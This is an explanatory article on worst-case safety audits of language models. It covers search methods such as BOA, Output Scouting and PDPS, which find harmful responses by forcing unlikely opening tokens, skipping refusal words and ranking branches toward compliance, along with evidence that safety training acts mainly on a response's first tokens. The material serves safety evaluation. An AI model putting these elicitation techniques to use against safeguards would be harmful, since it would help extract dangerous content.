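# Searching a language model's possible outputs as a worst-case safety audit

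## What does it mean to search everything a model could say?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A separate procedure picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the two steps repeat until the response is complete. Because the procedure usually involves chance, the same prompt can lead to many different responses, and a model that refuses a dangerous request nine hundred times may comply on the next try.

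Ordinary safety tests cover little of this range. A tester runs the model once or a few times on each of a list of harmful requests, and a judge, which may be a word list, a program, a classifier or another language model, decides which responses are harmful. If none are, the tester may change the prompt and try again. An output-space audit keeps the prompt fixed and works through the responses the model could have given. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treat inputs and outputs as two axes of safety evaluation and observe that existing work has mostly explored inputs. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, similarly object that most evaluations look at one fixed response per prompt, while deployed models sample their responses at random.

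### Probabilities, decoding rules and the response tree

One run of the model, called a forward pass, gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Lin and colleagues' conference slides, the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.06, which leaves 0.02 for the rest of the vocabulary.

What happens next depends on the decoding rule, the procedure that picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest one, so it gives a single fixed response. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k likeliest tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws from that set. Temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw: it raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales. A temperature T below 1 favours the likely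 tokens even more, and a temperature above 1 helps the unlikely ones. Applied to the four tokens in the example, the rules give these chances:

| Decoding rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 3 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
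| Temperature 0.5, no cut-off | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Suppose a three-token response starts with the fourth token, which has probability 0.06, and its second and third tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 given the tokens before them. At temperature 1 with no cut-off, the probability of the response is 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.027. Under greedy decoding, or either of the cut-offs in the table, it is zero. So "everything a model could say" depends on the decoding rule, and an audit result holds only for the rule the auditor used.

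The possible responses to a prompt form a tree, called the response tree. The prompt is the root, with one branch for each permitted first token. Each of those branches splits into one branch for each permitted second token, and so on, so every path from the root to an end point is one complete response. The tree grows quickly with response length. Lin and colleagues point out that ten permitted tokens at each of 20 steps give 10^20 responses. A machine that judged a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. Twenty tokens is only a sentence or so, and a 200-token answer with ten permitted tokens at each step has 10^200 possibilities.

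Most of those paths carry almost no probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated the entropy of a model's output, which measures how widely the probability spreads, and converted it into the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same spread. Near the start of a response, that number was as high as 12 for a base model, which has only general training on text, and as low as 1.2 for its counterpart with further training as an assistant. Over 20 steps, a tree with 12 branches per step has about 4 × 10^21 end points, while a tree with 1.2 has about 38.

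That number is the wrong one for a safety audit, even though it makes exhaustive search look feasible. Entropy describes where most of the probability lies, and a harmful response with a probability of one in a million barely changes it. Yang and colleagues also applied a top-p cut-off of 0.9 before measuring, and their tasks were things like exam questions and story writing. If a model has rare harmful responses, they are mostly in the part of the tree that this measurement leaves out.

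### Three questions to put to the tree

Even with the prompt, the decoding rule and the judge all fixed, auditors can want different things from a search.

An auditor may want to know whether a model has any harmful response with a probability above some threshold. Lin and colleagues call this the jailbreak oracle problem, and they built a search program, BOA, to address it. When the search finds such a response, anyone with the same model can check the response and its probability. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule one out, and how much confidence it gives depends on how thorough it was, because nobody can check all 10^20 possible responses.

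Choosing the threshold is hard because a response's probability shrinks with every token. A 200-token response in which the model gives each token a probability of 0.9 is very predictable, but its total probability is only 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10^-10, so a fixed threshold of one in a million would exclude it. Lin and colleagues therefore compare a harmful response's probability with the typical probability of responses of the same length, and let the user set how far below that a response can fall and still count.

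An auditor may instead want the harm probability, which is the total probability of all the responses to a prompt that the judge labels harmful, or equivalently the chance that a single sampled response is harmful. Angell and colleagues estimate this quantity. It can be substantial even when no single harmful response reaches the search threshold. If a prompt has a million harmful responses, each with a probability of 10^-9, their total probability is 10^-3, so about one in a thousand users who send that prompt gets a harmful reply. But each response is a thousand times below a threshold of 10^-6, so even a perfect search at that threshold would correctly return nothing.

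The numbers in that example are less contrived than they look. The predictable 200-token text above has a probability of about 10^-9, and a text with 20 places where either of two interchangeable words would fit has about a million variants, because 2^20 is about 1.05 million. A search can also find a witness when the harm probability is low. If the only harmful response has a probability of 2 × 10^-6, it passes the threshold, but the harm probability is also just 2 × 10^-6, five hundred times lower than in the example where the search found nothing. A witness does give a lower bound, since the harm probability cannot be smaller than the probability of the response found, but the absence of a witness gives no useful upper bound.

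Neither answer describes the harmful responses. A harm probability of 10^-3 might come from one set of dangerous instructions worded a million ways, or from many unrelated failures. The responses might be fluent and correct, or they might be garbled text that the judge wrongly flagged. These cases need different fixes, and someone has to read a varied set of witnesses to tell them apart.

### What repetition does to small probabilities

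If a prompt has probability p of producing a harmful response and users draw n independent responses to it, the average number of harmful responses is np. The chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 10^-6 and n = 1,000,000, the average is 1 and the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63%. With three million draws, the chance rises to 95%.

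Angell and colleagues use these same figures in a footnote about a service that answers a million queries a day, where they approximate the chance of at least one harmful response as np. The approximation works when np is well below 1. At np = 1 it overstates the chance, because some days have two or three harmful responses and others have none.

The same formula explains why small tests miss such cases. If p = 10^-6, a tester who draws 100 responses has a 99.99% chance of seeing no harmful response. The slides by Lin and colleagues show a request that the model refused in the first samples but answered with detailed harmful instructions in sample 1,431. If the probability of harm for that request was about 1 in 1,431, 100 samples had roughly a 7% chance of including a harmful response.

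Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no prompt attack. For each request, they compared a model's greedy response with 10,000 samples at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, and at least one harmful response to 74% of them across the 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The larger figures may be inflated, because more samples also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, it would report at least one harmful response for about 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the larger figures is due to judge error.

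### Why harmful responses end up improbable

Safety training generally teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without removing its harmful knowledge. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this training acts mainly on the opening of a response. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and, at each token of the answers, compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The trained models also varied little in how they began their responses. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, opened with one of two stock refusal phrases for 96.1% of the requests.

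A few tokens are enough because of the way response probabilities multiply. Split a harmful response into its first token and the remainder:

P(response) = P(first token) × P(remainder, given the first token)

Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The response then never occurs, although it would be certain if the model started one step further down the tree. Real models are less extreme. If the first factor is 10^-6 and the second is 0.5, the response has a probability of 5 × 10^-7, nearly all because of one unlikely token. In the experiments, models that started partway into a harmful answer went on to produce harmful content more than half the time, compared with almost never when they started normally.

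The steep drops in probability come early, and after them the branches look like ordinary text. Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that a search has to try unlikely tokens in the first few steps, since the likely ones mostly lead to refusals.

Qi and colleagues attribute the limited effect of safety training to its examples. Human writers do not naturally produce answers that begin by helping with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own responses, a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever reaches the later harmful tokens, so nothing penalises them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest well, and a token predicted with near certainty generates almost no training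 signal. Their proof assumes later-token probabilities close to 1, but they measured values around 0.5, so it supports the tendency more than the exact result. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different account, in which early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every prediction after them. It presents this as a property of all training on sequences, whatever the safety method.

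Neither explanation makes shallowness inevitable. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal after up to 100 tokens. This reduced the rate of harmful completions from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was started five tokens into a harmful answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training produced about three times as much total suppression of unsafe tokens as a standard method, with most of the advantage persisting between the 20th and the 100th token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request before it replies. In that model, the effect of training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision.

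Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, repeated the test of starting models part-way into harmful answers, using newer, widely used models and much longer openings. After 25 tokens, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for many of the models. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens, which would miss a model that changed the subject without explicitly refusing, so the protection may have failed somewhat less often than these rates suggest. They also found that a simple classifier could still recognise harmful content at any depth from the models' internal states, so the information needed to refuse was present but mostly did not lead to a refusal.

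Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. The two main studies suggest that the branches that decide whether a model refuses probably lie at different points in different models. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could predict refusal from the model's internal state at the first thinking token, with a score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the first fifth of the thinking, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found models whose internal signs of refusal stayed strong until the last few tokens of thinking, then collapsed. The collapse appeared in poorly aligned models, and Yin and colleagues saw little or none of it in models from the Phi and Qwen3 families, two of the four that Ri and colleagues tested. Ri and colleagues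 sampled only eight thinking traces per prompt, which is too few to rule out different outcomes at one in a million.

### Who can run such a search

A full tree search requires the next-token probabilities at each point it visits, the ability to continue from any partial response, and a known decoding rule. Developers have all three for their own models, and anyone with suitable hardware has them for an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Outsiders' access to the leading commercial models has become too limited for a full search.

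OpenAI's programming interface returns at most the 20 likeliest tokens at each position, and only for models that support the option, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. That would be enough to audit top-k sampling with k up to 20, but it covers the unrestricted tree poorly. A token that safety training has pushed down to a probability of 10^-6 will almost never be among the top 20, and such tokens matter most in the opening steps of a search. The newest models restrict access further. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for temperature, top-p and token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has similar limits. It rejects requests that use non-default temperature or top-p values or supply the start of the response, according to the documentation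 of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many models.

Outsiders can still send the same prompt many times and count the harmful responses. This estimates the probability of harm under the company's chosen decoding rule, but requires many samples when harm is rare. Outsiders can't use it to answer the threshold question, because it doesn't reveal the probability of any particular response. They also can't rely on reproducing a result, since OpenAI warns that repeated requests may give different outputs even when the user fixes the random seed, the number that is supposed to make a draw repeatable.

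## How does a tree search look for a harmful response above a likelihood threshold?

An auditor with full access to a model can use search to try to determine whether it has a harmful response above a likelihood threshold. *LLM Jailbreak Oracle* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this as the jailbreak oracle problem, which has five inputs: a model, a prompt, a decoding rule, a judge and a likelihood threshold. A yes answer must include the harmful response and its probability, and a no answer should include evidence that the search covered enough of the tree of possible outputs. The team's program, BOA, tries to find a harmful response above the threshold while visiting only a small fraction of the tree. They presented a revised version of the paper at the MLSys conference in 2026.

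### A threshold that shrinks with length

A fixed threshold low enough to admit long responses would also admit practically every short one. BOA therefore uses a different threshold for each length n:

τ(n) = ε × L(n)

Here L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of a response, taken over the model's generated responses of at least n tokens. The user chooses ε. With ε = 1, a harmful response must be at least as probable as the average response of its length to pass the threshold, while with ε = 10^-4 it can be up to 10,000 times less probable.

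The harmful responses BOA finds can be much rarer than one in every 10,000 generations, the rate Lin and colleagues infer from their default, ε = 10^-4. If a typical response involves two equally likely choices at each of 20 steps, its probability is 2^-20, or about one in a million. L(20) is then about 10^-6, and the threshold, ε × L(20), is about 10^-10. A harmful response right at the threshold would appear about once in ten billion samples.

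The explanation is roughly right when harmful answers vary in wording as much as ordinary ones do, because ε can then approximate the probability of harm. The tree in this example has about a million typical responses. If the harmful answer also came in about a million wordings, each with a probability of 10^-10, the chance of getting one of them would be 10^-4. But BOA stops at the first harmful response it finds and never checks how many similar ones exist.

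Real assistant models are more predictable than a coin flip per token, so the threshold is closer to one in 10,000 for short responses, but it is still far lower for long ones. Yang and colleagues confirmed on sampled text that the average log-probability per token gets close to the average entropy as a response gets longer. A typical n-token response therefore has a probability of about 1/B^n, where B is the effective number of equally likely next tokens. With B = 1.2, the low value they found at the start of an assistant model's responses, L(20) is about 1/38 and the threshold at ε = 10^-4 is about one in 380,000. At 200 tokens, the threshold is about 1.5 × 10^-20.

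These figures are rough because B usually falls as a response goes on, and L(n) is an average that a few very predictable responses can pull up, so the real threshold could be much higher. Still, for "once in 10,000" to hold for a single 200-token response, the average response would have to be nearly certain.

The definition calls for the L(n) of the prompt under audit, which is close to 1 if the model answers that prompt with the same refusal almost every time. In the 2025 experiments, however, Lin and colleagues estimated L(n) from a random selection of harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, a standard collection of test requests. Answers to harmless prompts vary much more than stock refusals do, so this choice lowers the threshold and lets BOA consider less probable responses. A witness at ε = 10^-4 is then up to 10,000 times less probable than an average answer to a harmless prompt. This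 comparison is a sensible way to decide how far to search, but it doesn't measure how often the model gives harmful responses.

### How BOA moves through the tree

BOA begins with ten ordinary samples. If the judge labels one of them harmful and its probability is above the threshold, the search ends. Ten samples have a 65% chance of finding a harm that occurs in 10% of responses, but only a 1% chance of finding one that occurs in 0.1%. If no sample meets both conditions, BOA moves on to a priority search.

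The priority search keeps a queue of partial responses, each with a score for how promising it looks. BOA takes the most promising one and extends it with each next token that the decoding rule permits. It drops any extension whose probability is below the threshold for its length, then scores the rest and adds them to the queue. Unlike ordinary sampling, which keeps every token it draws, BOA can abandon a branch that has turned into a refusal and go back to a better one near the root. The search stops when BOA finds a witness, empties the queue or runs out of time.

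The scores determine where BOA spends its search time. An ordinary judge can't supply them, because a four-word response usually contains nothing to call harmful or harmless, so the 2025 version of BOA generated ten continuations of up to 200 tokens from each partial response. A modified judge then gave each continuation a numerical score instead of a verdict. Its special rules for incomplete text allowed a compliant opening to score highly before any harmful content had appeared. The average became the partial response's score. If one of the continuations was already harmful and above the likelihood threshold, BOA returned it immediately.

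Ordinary sampling would make this look-ahead nearly useless, because most continuations would be refusals. BOA therefore gives every permitted token an equal chance for the first 20 tokens of a response, then follows the model's own probabilities to keep the text coherent. Suppose the decoding rule permits three tokens at each of the first two steps, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the model complies only if the least likely token is chosen both times. Under ordinary sampling, the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. With equal chances it is 1/9, about 44 times higher.

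The choice of 20 tokens is based on the finding that safety training mainly affects the opening of a response. Lin and colleagues consider 20 conservative for the models they tested, and say users can change it for models whose safety training affects tokens further into the response.

BOA also filters out refusals. For the 2025 version, Lin and colleagues collected responses to nearly 1,500 prompts, extracted the most common words in refusals and edited the list by hand down to 22. Words such as "cannot", "ethical" and "illegal" appeared in more than half of the refusals. BOA did not follow branches that contained a listed word, and it avoided those words even in its ten initial samples. The system diagram on the conference poster shows a separate refusal judge as the filter.

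The search takes a lot of computation. Under the 2025 settings, scoring one partial response could take 10 × 200 = 2,000 generated tokens and ten calls to the judge, which is itself a language model. Following a single path for 20 tokens, with two candidates to score at each step, could take 80,000 tokens and 400 calls. The conference system generates and judges responses in batches and caches them with their scores. Batching and caching affect how much of the tree BOA can cover before the time limit, but not what counts as a witness.

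### What BOA found

For the conference version, Lin and colleagues ran BOA on 128 prompts and eight models, with a limit of 600 seconds per prompt. Testing one model would take about 21 hours if every search used its full time. On Llama 3.1 8B at ε = 10^-4, BOA found a witness for 31 prompts (24.2%), compared with 18 (14.1%) for beam search and 15 (11.7%) for ordinary sampling.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses at each step and discards the rest. Its small advantage over sampling is unsurprising because a safety-trained model's most probable openings are mostly refusals. BOA can keep a less probable opening if the look-ahead suggests that it leads to a harmful response.

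BOA found a witness for 12.5% of the prompts at ε = 1, 24.2% at ε = 10^-4 and 31.25% at ε = 10^-8. The result at ε = 1 means that for 16 of the 128 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful response at least as probable as the average response of that length. Sampling succeeded for a similar number of prompts, 15, as one would expect if it mostly finds responses of ordinary probability.

BOA found harmful responses for nine more prompts at ε = 10^-8 than at ε = 10^-4. Although lowering ε can only add qualifying responses, the number found could have fallen because BOA had a larger tree to search in the same 600 seconds. It is unclear how much those nine prompts matter. In the coin-flip example, ε = 10^-8 puts the threshold at about 10^-14, and a response that improbable appears about once in a hundred trillion samples. It would be a practical concern only if it had a very large number of close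 variants.

The conflict between a lower threshold and thorough coverage was clearer in the 2025 experiments, in which Lin and colleagues tested five models on 90 prompts for up to 25 minutes per prompt. They tried a staged search, which starts with a large ε, moves to smaller values and keeps every witness it finds, since a response that passes a strict threshold also passes a looser one. The staged search raised the final discovery rate for Llama 3.1 8B by about ten percentage points, so the direct search at a small ε had missed witnesses that met its own threshold.

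Discovery rates from different set-ups are hard to compare. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 52.2% in the 2025 experiments and 24.2% in the conference version, both at ε = 10^-4. The prompts, the time limit and parts of the program had changed, so the drop isn't evidence that the later search was worse. Within the 2025 experiments, rates ranged from 5.6% for Llama 2 7B to 90% for Vicuna 7B, an older open chatbot. Lin and colleagues also ran BOA with other decoding rules and on prompts from published attacks, and often found considerably higher rates.

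### When the search finds nothing

BOA can fail to find a witness because it runs out of time or because it exhausts the tree, leaving no branches in the queue to follow. The conference results for Llama 3.1 8B and for a model with 70 billion parameters differ mainly in how often each of these happened. The last column gives the share of prompts that could have a qualifying harmful response, assuming that none exists where the search exhausted the tree and that any number of the timed-out searches would eventually have found one.

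| Model | Witness found | Timed out | Exhausted | Possible share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 89 | 8 | 24.2% to 93.8% |
| 70B model | 17 | 53 | 58 | 13.3% to 54.7% |

We can't tell from these results which model has a qualifying harmful response for more of the prompts, because the two ranges overlap from 24.2% to 54.7%. The 70B model looks almost twice as safe if we count only witnesses. The 8B model's range is so wide because about 70% of its searches timed out.

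Branching explains much of the difference in the number of exhausted searches. The 8B model had an average of 2.33 candidates per step, against 1.77 for the 70B model, and this gap compounds with depth. After 20 steps, a tree with 2.33 branches per step has about 22 million end points, while a tree with 1.77 has about 91,000. After 50 steps, the first tree is roughly 900,000 times as large as the second. Larger models also take longer per forward pass on the same hardware, so speed probably doesn't explain the 70B model's 58 exhausted searches.

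Even with only 1.77 branches per step, a 200-token tree would have more than 10^49 end points, too many for any program to search in ten minutes. In the trees that BOA exhausted, the branches must therefore have ended much nearer to the root. Most likely, the decoding rule permitted only a few openings, nearly all of them refusals, and the filter cut those off.

BOA can miss a harmful response above its threshold even when it exhausts the search, because the threshold falls with length. A partial response below the threshold can therefore have continuations that are above the threshold for their own length. If the threshold were fixed and there were no filter, an exhausted search would prove that no harmful response lies above it, since a response can only become less probable as it gets longer. For example, if ε = 10^-4, L(2) = 0.5 and L(200) = 10^-20, then τ(2) is 5 × 10^-5 and τ(200) is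 10^-24. Suppose the first two tokens of a harmful response have a joint probability of 10^-5 and the other 198 have a probability of 0.85 each. The complete response has a probability of about 10^-19, which is far above τ(200) and ten times the average for its length, so it qualifies as a witness under the formal definition. The algorithm in the 2025 paper would still drop it at the second token, because 10^-5 is below τ(2).

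This matters in practice because safety training tends to make the start of a harmful response very unlikely but leave the rest ordinary and predictable. A search could avoid the problem by following a partial response for as long as some continuation might still qualify, but it would then have to keep many more branches open.

The refusal filter can also cause the search to miss harmful responses. One response in the appendix of the 2025 paper opens by declining to write a thread of climate misinformation, then provides a sample thread anyway. If the filter rejected the response based on its opening, the search would never reach the harmful part. The filter could also reject a response that fully complies with a harmful request because it contains a word like "illegal".

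Lin and colleagues have described negative results in quite different ways. In the 2025 paper, they call them "inherently provisional" in one place, but elsewhere treat exhausted searches as definitive and as a guarantee that attack-based testing can't offer. They also propose that companies certify models before release, for instance by proving that no harmful response to a standard set of prompts has a probability above 10^-6. The abstract of the conference version still lists "model certification" among BOA's uses. On the poster, however, they call BOA a falsification tool and say that a successful search proves a jailbreak, while a failed one gives "coverage, not safety."

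Even a flawless search can miss harm that is spread over many improbable responses. BOA also doesn't track the total probability of the branches it hasn't visited, so when it times out, the auditor can't tell whether it has covered nearly all of the model's output distribution or very little of it.

In their slides, Lin and colleagues object to ordinary testing because finite sampling can never reveal how many more unsafe outputs exist. This is also true of a search that runs out of time. Repeated sampling that finds no harm at least supports a statistical limit on the probability of harm, which 89 timeouts do not.

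### Searching by probability

BOA uses a judge to choose where to search. An earlier method, *Output Scouting* (Bell and Fonseca, 2024), used the probabilities of the responses instead. Bell and Fonseca imagined an auditor who can query a model 1,000 times and doesn't want most of those queries to return typical responses.

Always picking the least likely token is a poor solution because improbable responses need not be harmful. It also doesn't always produce the least likely response. In an example from Bell and Fonseca, the least likely first token has a probability of 0.1 and its least likely successor has a probability of 0.3, so the pair has a probability of 0.03. A different first token has a probability of 0.2, but one of its successors has a probability of 0.05, so that pair has a probability of 0.01.

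Output Scouting draws each response's tokens at an auxiliary temperature and records each token's probability under the model's real settings. After fewer than ten trial responses, it fits a curve that predicts a response's probability from the auxiliary temperature. It uses the curve to choose a temperature for each new query, so that the collection of responses approaches a target distribution, and refits the curve as results come in. An auditor can aim for an even spread of probabilities or for mostly improbable responses.

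Bell and Fonseca tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six yes-or-no questions where a yes could do serious harm, such as whether it is all right to ignore a court summons. They limited responses to 30 tokens and recommended that humans judge them. For each question and model, they compared 1,000 ordinary samples with 1,000 scouted responses, which were chosen using a target that favoured improbable ones. Across the six questions, scouting found 155 harmful answers from Llama and ordinary sampling found 27. For Mistral, the totals were 228 and 5. Scouting found 43 harmful answers from each model to the question of whether an employer could fire someone for being pregnant, and ordinary sampling found none.

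These counts don't indicate how often users would see such answers. The base temperature was 0.5, and the auxiliary temperature could go as high as 10. Bell and Fonseca also reported normalised probabilities (the geometric mean of the token probabilities), which can make very rare text look fairly common. Llama's scouted harmful answers about the court summons had an average normalised probability of 0.063. For a 30-token response, that is a total probability of about 10^-36, so low that no user would ever see that particular response. The harmful answers from ordinary sampling averaged 0.50, or about 10^-9 at the same length.

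Some of the scouted answers were much more probable. The highest normalised values were close to 0.6, which gives a 30-token answer a probability of about 2 × 10^-7. Bell and Fonseca suspect that users and researchers greatly underestimate the risk of catastrophic responses, and their ordinary samples support this better than the scouted ones. On a question about a dangerous dose of a common painkiller, 17 of Llama's 1,000 ordinary responses were harmful.

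Bell and Fonseca acknowledge that the method explores only a fraction of the tree. With 30 permitted tokens at each of 30 steps, the tree could have about 2 × 10^44 end points. They also acknowledge that very high auxiliary temperatures produced unintelligible text, which they discarded. Scouting cannot search near a harmful response it has found, because each query starts again from the prompt.

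### Searching for variety

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) describe a more recent method, PDPS, in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models through Efficient Diverse Response Sampling*. They reasoned that a small but varied set of responses should contain harmful ones, because refusals resemble one another and harmful answers usually mean something quite different. PDPS generates many short openings and repeatedly discards those that add little variety.

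To produce 16 responses, PDPS samples 1,024 openings of 64 tokens and keeps 256 of them. It extends those by 64 tokens and keeps 64 of them, extends these by 128 tokens and keeps 16, and then extends the last 16 by 256 tokens. At each cut, it looks for a set of partial responses with high token probabilities and large average distances between their meanings, which it measures from the model's internal states. Finding the best set would take too long, so it builds the set one response at a time, which guarantees at least half of the best achievable score.

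The judge evaluates responses only after they are complete. Hajra and colleagues considered scoring partial responses for harm, but warn that this would give the search the judge's blind spots and may cause it to miss new kinds of failure. BOA's look-ahead has the same risk.

PDPS was tested on two Llama 2 and two Qwen models, with 100 requests from each of four collections. When each method produced 16 responses per request, at least one was harmful for an average of 83% of requests with PDPS, 45% with ordinary sampling, and 43% with diverse beam search, which penalises similarity between its partial responses. With 64 responses, the figures were 96%, 70% and 61%.

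The comparison gives both methods the same number of finished responses, but PDPS generates many more tokens. It uses up to 94,208 tokens to produce its 16 responses, while 16 ordinary responses of 512 tokens use 8,192. Generating 94,208 tokens would be enough for 184 ordinary responses. Since 64 ordinary responses succeeded for 70% of requests with about a third as many tokens, the advantage of PDPS at equal token counts is probably much smaller than the reported difference between 83% and 45%.

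PDPS compares more favorably with brute force, which completes all 1,024 responses. The 64-response version achieved at least 97% of the brute-force success rate for every combination of model and collection, in 8% to 29% of the time. It also leaves far fewer responses to read, and they are more varied. In one experiment, Hajra and colleagues further trained a model to avoid harmful responses, using examples of them. Before this training, 64 ordinary samples included a harmful response for 75% of requests. Afterwards, the figure was 24% with examples from PDPS, 36% with examples from ordinary sampling and 41% with examples from diverse beam search.

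Variety helps less when harmful openings are very rare. If all the harmful responses to a prompt share an opening with a probability of 10^-6, there is only a 0.1% chance that any of the 1,024 initial samples in PDPS will contain it, and later steps can't recover an opening missing from those samples. BOA could still find it by listing the permitted tokens, if the opening stayed above its threshold. On Qwen3 32B, sampling 1,024 complete responses to each request in the AdvBench collection yielded a harmful one for only 56% of requests. PDPS with 64 responses reached 43%, so discarding partial responses lost about a quarter of the brute-force successes. Ordinary sampling with 64 responses reached 15%.

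In the 2025 experiments on Llama 2 7B, BOA exhausted the tree for 93.3% of its prompts, and Lin and colleagues took this as proof that those prompts had no qualifying harmful response. But Hajra and colleagues drew 1,024 ordinary responses per request from the same model and found a harmful one for 73% of requests from AdvBench, which also supplied a third of BOA's prompts. On the other three collections, the figure was between 88% and 97%.

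Different judges may account for part of this, but the decoding rules probably matter more. Hajra and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off, while BOA used the developer's recommended settings for Llama 2, a temperature of 0.6 and top-p with p = 0.9. Suppose that at temperature 1, the first token is a refusal token with probability 0.8 and a compliant token with probability 0.2. A temperature of 0.6 changes these probabilities to about 0.91 and 0.09, and the top-p cut-off then removes the compliant token. BOA therefore never searches the responses that begin with that token, although they would make up one in five samples at temperature 1 with no cut-off.

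## Can a search prove limits on the probability of a harmful response?

A search that stops at the first harmful response gives a lower bound on the probability of harm, usually a weak one, but no upper bound. An auditor who wants to show that a prompt leads to harm at most once in 10,000 responses needs another method. Ordinary sampling is the obvious starting point, because statisticians have known since the 1930s how to calculate such bounds from samples.

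### What sampling alone can prove

Suppose an auditor draws n responses to a prompt and the judge flags x of them as harmful. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) showed how to turn these two counts into a range for the underlying probability of harm. At the usual 95% confidence level, the upper limit is the probability at which x or fewer harmful responses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the probability at which x or more would be equally rare. Over repeated audits, at least 95% of these ranges will contain the true probability. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require intervals whose real confidence never falls below the stated level.

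If all n responses are harmless, the upper limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7/n

With 100 harmless samples, the upper limit on the harm probability is 3.6%, and with 10,000 it is about one in 2,700. An auditor who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the limit to about 3/n. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response in 10,000 samples for about 82% of the requests, so the one-in-2,700 limit applies to each of those. But each limit has up to a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so across 313 requests, about eight limits could be wrong.

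The lower limit is zero whenever all the samples are harmless, because a model that never gives a harmful response would produce the same data. It rises above zero only after the judge flags a response, which takes about 1/p samples on average. Even then, the range can be wide. One harmful response in a million samples puts the probability between 2.5 × 10^-8 and 5.6 × 10^-6, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower one.

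In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) tested one prompt at two temperatures. At 0.7, they saw no harmful responses, and the lower limit on the probability of a harmful response stayed at zero. At 1.0, they saw four harmful responses, and the limits jumped when these appeared. Drawing more samples can therefore raise an auditor's upper limit.

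### Adding up harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues avoid this by using the probabilities that the model assigns to its responses. The model can produce only one response at a time, so the probabilities of different witnesses add up, and several witnesses together give a higher lower bound than any one of them. The probabilities of the harmful end points in any partly built response tree therefore sum to a valid lower bound. Given the judge and the decoding rule, this bound holds with certainty, not just with 95% confidence, even if a bad search makes it too low to be useful.

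The search can therefore use a guide that nobody has proved reliable. Nazeri and colleagues take 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from an unrestricted model and find the difference between the average internal states that the two groups produce in the audited model. This difference gives a direction associated with harm. They score each partial response by multiplying its probability by a measure of how closely its internal state follows that direction, with a bonus for short responses so that the search doesn't abandon them too early.

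The program repeatedly expands the partial response with the highest score, adding a branch for each of the 10 or 20 next tokens that the decoding rule permits. If the judge flags a new branch, the program adds the branch's whole probability to the bound and stops following it. This assumes that a harmful text stays harmful whatever comes after it. After using half its budget this way, the program extends the most promising branches one at a time, always adding the most probable next token, until the judge flags them or they reach 128 tokens. The published pseudocode for this second half doesn't remove a branch after counting it. A working program must remove it, or it could count the same probability twice and make the bound unsound.

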